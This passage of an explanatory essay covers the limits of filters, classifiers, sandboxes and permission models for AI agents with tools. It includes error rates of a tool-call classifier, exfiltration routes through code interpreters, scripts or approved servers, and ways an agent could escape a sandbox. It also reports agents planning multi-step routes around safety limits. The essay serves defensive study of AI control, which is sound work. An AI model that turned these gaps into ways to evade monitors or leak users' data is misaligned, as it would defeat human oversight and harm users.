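With constrained decoding, the model still begins with "a" 60% of the time, and the filter then forces it to write "x", so the share of "ax" rises to 60%.

The grammar also has to work on the same units as the tokens. If a vocabulary splits a character such as ∀ between two tokens, the software has to allow the second token after the first. A parser that reads characters can't do this, which is why SynCode 0.2.0 crashed. Firestone and colleagues report results on 100 tasks in which the model had to respond to a tweet with exactly one emoji. Version 0.2.0 crashed on all of them, so its accuracy was 0%. Version 0.3.0, which works on bytes, never crashed and reached 62% accuracy.

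Version 0.3.0 wrote an emoji every time, so the other 38% were presumably valid emojis that did not match the tweet. The grammar could ensure that the output was an emoji, but not that it was the right one. Newer work, such as *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), defines its grammars over bytes from the outset.

### What the text of a program leaves open

A filter on text can check a program's spelling and grammar, but this guarantees little about the files the program will write. The line `shutil.copy("a.txt", "b.txt")` names two files but includes none of their contents, so it is the same whether it copies a shopping list or a customer's bank details.

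In general, the file that a program writes depends on its code $c$ and its environment $e$, which includes the files on the disk, the time and any data from the network:

$$\text{file} = F(c, e)$$

A filter that reads only the code must give it the same verdict in every environment. If the code produces an acceptable file in one environment and an unacceptable one in another, that verdict is wrong in one of them. The filter can therefore guarantee only what holds for the code in every environment.

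Even in a fixed environment, code doesn't have to resemble its output. The PNG line from earlier is plain ASCII, but the file it writes begins with a byte that is not valid text. Searching the code for a word therefore can't replace searching the file.

### Why no checker can predict every program

A better filter might work out what the code will do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that no such filter can be right about every program. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

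No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever writes the word "hello" to a file. Suppose a checker could. If a program $P$ writes no files and we add a last line that writes "hello" to one, the longer program writes the word exactly when $P$ finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such $P$ finishes, which is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. For instance, $P$ might go through the odd numbers and stop at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The checker would then have to determine whether such a number exists.

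Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A program with limited memory and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. But a gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ possible states, far too many to check.

Rice's theorem also does not rule out a checker that is right about most programs, or one that blocks every program it cannot verify. The second kind can guarantee that no unacceptable file gets through, but it will block some harmless programs. Glukhov and colleagues go too far when they conclude that judging the content of text in general is undecidable, because this proof concerns the behaviour of programs. The theorem does not apply to judging whether a short letter contains an insult, though that may be hard for other reasons.

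### Restricting the language

A developer can avoid the problem by accepting only programs whose behaviour is easy to check. For example, a calculator tool might accept only formulas made of numbers, brackets and the four arithmetic signs. A parser can confirm that a formula follows these rules, and evaluating such a formula always finishes and never writes files.

Restrictions can also depend on the environment. Zhang and colleagues studied programs that follow the grammar but refer to things that don't exist, such as a missing database column. When the model could choose any column name, all 90 queries in one set included a column that didn't exist. Their software reads the available names before the model writes one and blocks all others. This rules out invented names, and in their database tests the share of queries with the right result rose from 76% to 100%. Generation was about 17%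 slower on average than without constraints.

The filter guarantees that a name exists, but the model still has to pick the right one. *AGDecode* (2026) describes a broader form of this trade-off, in which constraints on meaning can exclude more errors than constraints on grammar but are more complex and take longer to run.

A restricted language also gives up part of what makes a code interpreter useful, such as the ability to write any file.

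### Running the code and inspecting the result

Software can run a program in a sandbox and inspect the file it writes instead of predicting the output. A time limit stops programs that would never finish. Because the file is a finite sequence of bytes, many tests on it have definite results, such as whether it is smaller than a megabyte, begins with the PNG signature or has a particular SHA-256 hash. These results don't depend on how the program produced the bytes.

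The developer has to run such a test before the file leaves the sandbox. The result covers only that file, since the same program may write a different one tomorrow. If the file is itself a program, Rice's theorem applies again, and a test of its bytes can't settle what it will do when run. Other properties, such as whether a picture shows a particular person, have no exact test, so the developer has to rely on a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

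A check on the text that a tool returns to the model can't prevent damage from the tool call, because the tool has already acted. This doesn't matter for a web search, which normally changes nothing, but a warning about the output of a delete command comes too late to save the file. These checks are mainly useful for protecting the model from instructions planted in a web page or document.

Data can also be checked where it leaves the system. A rule at the network boundary can allow connections only to listed addresses, and it applies to every program in the sandbox, whatever its code looks like. Glukhov and colleagues recommend such methods from computer security, including access controls and limits on where information may flow. Permissions work similarly, so if the operating system denies a program write access to a folder, the program can't change the files there.

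Permissions based on a command's name are much weaker. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that let certain commands run without their approval. A rule that allows `python` checks only that word, so it lets any Python program run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), such rules are common and practically equivalent to allowing every command.

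### A classifier on tool calls

Where no exact rule is available, developers use classifiers, which are models trained or instructed to sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action without asking the user. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and removes the results of earlier calls because they may contain planted instructions.

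Tools that only read or search skip the classifier, as do edits to files inside the project folder. For everything else, a fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the call, a second stage reasons about the call before deciding. The classifier is instructed to evaluate what a command would do, including the contents of any script the agent has written and is now trying to run. The table gives the error rates at the system's launch.

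| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls missed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial examples | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous calls through. The 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up some code has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. The wording of the command can't settle whether the user agreed, because that depends on what the user meant.

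In further tests described in the August 2026 article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's commands and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers had nothing to lose in the artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. But real users also approve 97% of such requests, which suggests that many hardly read them.

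Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with artificial examples designed to find its weaknesses. The share of examples it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. One change was to give the classifier facts that are not in the command. Before the agent uploads code, the software checks whether the destination is public or private, because the same upload command can be routine for a private destination and a leak for a public one.

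A separate filter scans the results of tool calls for planted instructions and adds a warning for the model. In an outside test of the whole system, none of 720 attempts to mislead the agent with such instructions succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the filter works, because even without these safeguards only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

Anthropic states that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. According to Anthropic's settings guide, fixed rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval for it take effect before the classifier runs, so they don't depend on it.

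### Limits on classifiers for text

Classifiers for ordinary replies can have very low error rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction. A small classifier checks the model's internal activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger one, which checks the prompt and reply together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness.

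These figures cover only past attempts, and a future attempt may differ from all of them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, no efficient filter can work for every model. For any language model, there is another that runs about equally fast and whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even if the filter is allowed to run for longer than the model.

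Ball and colleagues prove that no filter can be guaranteed to work for all models and all kinds of harm. Their proof constructs both the harmful model and the measure of harm, so it does not show that any existing model behaves like the constructed one. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model can't make it safe, goes further than the theorem supports. A filter for one model and one well-defined kind of harm may still work well, but only tests can show whether it does.

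## What is the set of actions open to an agent with tools?

An agent can do harm through a series of tool calls even if a filter has correctly approved each one. To judge what the agent could cause, we have to consider sequences of calls and how each sequence changes the files, accounts and other systems the agent can affect.

### From a list of tools to a set of states

The *effective action space* is the set of all states that an agent can bring about through permitted tool calls within its budget. Let $s_0$ be the state at the start, including the contents of disks, accounts and the model's context. If every call $c_i$ is permitted and $B$ is the limit on tokens, the effective action space is

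$$R_B(s_0) = \Big\{\, s : s_0 \xrightarrow{c_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{c_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{c_n} s, \quad \sum_i \mathrm{cost}(c_i) \le B \,\Big\}.$$

Limits on time and money work the same way. Some results depend on outside events, such as another person's reply. In those cases, a state belongs to the set if at least one possible outcome of those events leads to it.

A list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to the actions open to it, because one tool can allow more actions than several others combined. A dictionary, a weather service and a currency converter together change nothing outside the model's context, while a command line can run any program the model writes. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) similarly notes that several search services let an agent do the same thing, but a single connection to GitHub, a site for sharing code, lets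 it both read proposed changes and add new code.

What an agent can do depends as much on the data it can reach as on its tools. An agent with a command line can send mail in a company's name only if it has the password for the company's mail account, which may be stored on the computer. The agent's options also depend on how many tokens it can use. Reading 10,000 files of 1,000 tokens each into the context takes 10 million tokens, but a program of a few dozen tokens can search them all.

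The effective action space, like feasible support, is the same for a trained model and one with random weights if they have the same tools and permissions.

### Two harmless tools and a code interpreter

Suppose an agent has one tool that reads its user's private files and another that sends messages to anyone. With only the first, it can read a file but can show the contents only to the user, who already has access to them. With only the second, it can message strangers but doesn't have the file's contents. With both, it can read the file in one call and send it to a stranger in the next.

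*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each call, but together the calls send salary data outside the company. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes writing safety requirements for data flows and sequences of tools.

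*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, a way to communicate externally, and exposure to untrusted content, such as a web page with planted instructions. The first two are enough to put disclosure of the data in the agent's effective action space. The untrusted content makes disclosure more likely and can let an attacker choose the recipient.

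A code interpreter adds further possibilities, depending on what its programs can access.

| What the agent can now do | Access the program needs |
|---|---|
| Compress or encrypt the contents without copying errors, so that a search of the message for the original text finds nothing | None, if the model types the contents into the program |
| Search thousands of files in one call | Files |
| Send a file without using the message tool | Files and network |
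| Send a file whose contents never enter the model's context | Files and network |
| Leave behind a program that acts after the session ends | Somewhere to save the program, and a way to start it later |

If the agent can run programs that read the file and connect to the internet, removing the message tool no longer prevents disclosure. But an interpreter without file or network access can only calculate, so by itself it adds no way to disclose the file.

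### The closure model

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a way to compute which combinations are dangerous. The model starts with a finite set $V$ of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule $(S, T)$ means that an agent with all the capabilities in $S$ also gains those in $T$. The *closure* $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ of a starting set $A$ is everything the agent can gain by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, then $A$ is safe when

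$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing.$$

The file example needs three rules. An agent that can read the private file and send data can disclose the file, which is forbidden. An agent that can run code can read the file if it has access to the disk where the file is stored, and it can send data if it has network access. The table shows what an agent can do with different starting sets of abilities.

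| Starting set | What the rules add | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing | Yes |
| Send | Nothing | Yes |
| Read, send | Disclose | No |
| Code, disk | Read | Yes |
| Code, network | Send | Yes |
| Code, disk, network | Read and send, then disclose | No |

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The first three rows prove it. This can't happen if every rule has a single precondition, because each chain of rules then begins with one capability, and that capability belongs to one of the two sets. The mathematics is elementary, and Spera acknowledges that similar effects were already known in logic and computer security. The theorem means that a developer who checks the safety of two agents or two tools separately hasn't established that the combination is safe.

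The closure is easy to compute. A program keeps a counter of missing preconditions for every rule and lowers it whenever the agent gains one of them. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds the rule's results. With $n$ capabilities, $m$ rules and at most $k$ preconditions per rule, the number of steps grows in proportion to

$$n + mk,$$

which is 12 for the file example. Larger cases are also manageable. With 1,000 private files and 100 possible recipients, a separate rule for each pair gives 100,000 rules, which a computer can process almost instantly.

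Two of the paper's other results are wrong, though neither affects the main theorem or the method for computing the closure. Spera claims that the gain from adding a capability never increases as the starting set grows. But adding "send" to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to a set containing only "read" gains two, because the two together also allow disclosure. The paper's guarantee for choosing new capabilities one by one depends on this claim. Spera also claims that checking whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any member makes it safe, is coNP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large cases. But the check takes only one closure computation for the whole set and one for each member removed. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take very long, because there may be exponentially many of them.

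Spera examined 900 task records from two public collections and found joint preconditions in 42.6% of them. This figure is approximate because an automatic rule identified many of the cases. It does not measure how often a combination leads to harm.

The model's simplicity makes the closure too large in some respects. Capabilities are permanent once gained, so an access code that expires after ten minutes counts forever. The rules don't track the resources each call uses, so a sequence of a billion calls counts the same as a sequence of two. They also can't include exceptions, such as a message that goes out unless a reviewer blocks it. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that the model is equivalent to a simple logic of if-then rules without variables. A single rule therefore can't cover "any file" or "any recipient", which is why the larger example needed 100,000 rules.

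A missing rule has the opposite effect and is more dangerous, because it can make an unsafe set appear safe. A developer might be able to list every relevant combination of a few narrow tools, but nobody can list everything that programs run in a code interpreter might do with the files and services they can access. With a code interpreter, a verdict of "safe" therefore means only that the listed rules don't lead to a forbidden capability.

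### Affordances and capabilities

The usual terms in AI safety for what an agent can do come from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a proposal from Apollo Research by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. The proposal uses *affordances* to mean the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that let it affect the world, such as internet access or a code interpreter. The word is older, and Khoo and colleagues trace their use of it to a 1991 paper on technology design.

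Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three sets of capabilities. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do with any affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its present position. In their example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers but could browse to an online calculator. The addition is then outside its contextual capabilities but within its reachable ones.

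In these terms, giving a model a code interpreter leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged and enlarges the other two sets. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a system before its developer expands its affordances, even if the model itself has not changed.

Reachable capabilities come closest to the effective action space, because an agent's permitted calls may include ways to get more tools, such as installing software or opening an account. But Sharkey and colleagues count only useful behaviour and exclude the random output of an untrained system. A model with random weights and command-line access therefore has a large effective action space but almost no reachable capabilities.

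Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, build on these terms in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report on preventing AI systems from escaping human control. They argue that experts don't yet agree on which capabilities, or what level of them, would let a system escape, but that policymakers can meanwhile limit where a system operates, its affordances, and its *permissions* (the authorisations to use those affordances). For example, a system may have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them. A system with permission to publish still can't do so if it can't connect to the site.

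The table applies these terms to email.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Affordance | A connection to a mail server |
| Permission | The system may read mail but not send it |
| Absolute capability | The system could run a mail campaign if it had an account |
| Contextual capability | It can summarise today's mail |
| Reachable capability | It can open an account on another site and send mail from there |
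| Propensity | It tends to send mail without asking first |

Stix and colleagues advise developers to grant only the affordances and permissions that a task needs, and to consider every action that an affordance could enable. Considering every action is practical for a tool that reads a calendar, but not for a code interpreter, which can run far too many programs to review. Stix and colleagues also warn that limiting access makes systems less useful, so economic pressure will work against it, and that a future system might persuade people to grant it more access.

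Khoo and colleagues' Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, written for organisations that deploy agents, instead defines capabilities as actions that a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. This is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities. The framework lists 13 capabilities, including running code, managing files, making purchases and communicating officially for an organisation, and links them to known risks and recommended safeguards.

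Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. A research assistant that searches the web has three of the capabilities and 38 applicable risks, of which ten are serious enough to need safeguards. A coding agent that builds and installs web applications has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 need safeguards. Part of the difference comes from a stricter threshold for the coding agent, so the two totals aren't directly comparable as measures of danger.

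This approach is easier to use than a list of every reachable state, and a new search service doesn't require a new analysis. But it mostly considers capabilities one at a time. Khoo and colleagues treat dangers from interacting capabilities as a common form of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. An example could be two harmless tools that together disclose a private file. Thirteen capabilities form only 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, so an organisation could review those combinations as well.

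### What an agent could do and what it is likely to do

A developer can plan for everything in the effective action space or concentrate on what the agent is likely to do. A similar choice arises in computer security. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* defines a program's permissions as the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. A program's authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. If Alice has permission to read a password file and sends copies to Bob, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission.

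Analysing permissions alone can sometimes show that Bob could never learn the contents. Otherwise, it leaves the possibility open. If we also know that Alice's program never sends copies, we may be able to rule it out. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of these ideas, with separate bounds based on how permissions are arranged and on behaviour.

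For an agent with a command line and open internet access, the answer to almost every question about what the user's account can do is "maybe" under the cautious analysis. That answer is correct, but it doesn't help a developer decide which dangers to address first, and it is the same for two models that behave very differently. Jiang and colleagues gave five models the same tools and 56 tasks designed to provoke forbidden flows of data. Without their safeguard, the attacks succeeded in 67.8% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and 25.2% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both models could reach the same states.

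Predictions about behaviour are more specific, but they depend on tests. A programmer can sometimes read Alice's program and prove that it never sends copies, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that tests can show that a system is capable of something but can't conclusively show that it isn't. To establish that a system doesn't tend to behave in some way, testers need a representative sample of the situations it will meet.

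Suppose an agent discloses a private file in one session out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 sessions would miss this about 90% of the time, since $(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$. A million sessions with real users would produce about 100 disclosures. There could be many more if attackers can find the situations that trigger the behaviour.

The tests also have to include the tools, because good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models with and without tools under identical prompts and rules. Models that followed the rules in text broke them when they had tools, and some agents made multi-step plans to get around safety limits without being told to.

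For serious and irreversible outcomes, such as the disclosure of a private key, showing that the agent's permissions rule out the outcome is worth more than a low failure rate in tests, because it holds whatever the model writes. Test results are more useful for ordinary mistakes, which a developer can tolerate if they are rare and easy to undo. Removing access the agent doesn't need also makes a cautious analysis more informative, because the analysis can then rule out more outcomes.

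### Making the reachable set smaller

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the effect of narrow permissions with two Unix commands that copy the same file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

A tool that receives one open file gives an agent a far smaller effective action space than a tool that accepts any file name. The commands `cp a.txt b.txt` and `cat < a.txt > b.txt` show the difference. `cp` receives two file names, and to open whichever files the user names, it needs access to every file the user can open. In the second command, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs access to nothing else. Today's systems usually run both programs with all the user's permissions anyway.

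A limit on an agent's actions has to cover the programs it runs as well as its own tools. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. But a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a stronger boundary, in which the operating system limits file access and network connections.

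Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must limit both network and file access. An agent could send out private keys it can read if its network access isn't limited, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access isn't. In the closure model, cutting off either the disk or the network is enough to prevent disclosure only if no other rule lets the agent restore that access.

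| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to a folder | Changes to its files | Disclosure of their contents |
| No access to a folder | Changes and disclosure | The same harms to other folders |
| No network access | Sending data to a server, downloading programs | Damage to files that the agent can change |
| Connections only to approved servers | Direct contact with other servers | Disclosure through an approved server |

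The last row matters because useful agents often need some network access. Anthropic warns that any permitted connection can leak data the agent can read. For example, an agent allowed to connect only to GitHub could copy a private file into a public project there if it has an account.

Developers can also change which tools are available during a task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats each visible tool as temporary authority and proposes showing dangerous ones, such as a tool that transfers money, only when a step requires them and someone has authorised their use. This alone doesn't solve the problem in the file example, because if the agent reads the private file and receives the message tool an hour later, the file's contents may still be in its context.

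Jiang and colleagues' system, ChainCaps, addresses this by attaching a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When a tool $t$ combines inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into an output $y$, the output keeps only the destinations that all the inputs and the tool allow:

$$D(y) = D(t) \cap D(x_1) \cap \cdots \cap D(x_k).$$

If salary data may appear only on the user's screen and public news may go anywhere, a summary of both may appear only on the screen. Combined data may go only where all its sources allow, so no chain of calls can give it a destination that one of them forbids, unless someone grants an explicit exception. This guarantee covers only data movements that the software can observe, and it requires correct descriptions of the tools and data sources.

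With ChainCaps, attacks succeeded in at most 4.8% of runs, and the five models still completed between 96% and 100% of harmless tasks. On a harder set of harmless tasks, it wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% when it cleared the accumulated restrictions between tasks. These errors occur because the software can't identify which parts of the context influenced a new message, so it applies the restrictions of everything the model has read. The descriptions had an even larger effect. In one comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts had written them, but only 27.3% with naive ones.

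Many of the remaining failures involved the command line. An agent could write a script to run later or pass data from one program to another, outside the part of the system that ChainCaps monitors. Jiang and colleagues suggest closing this gap with checks in the operating system or on the network.
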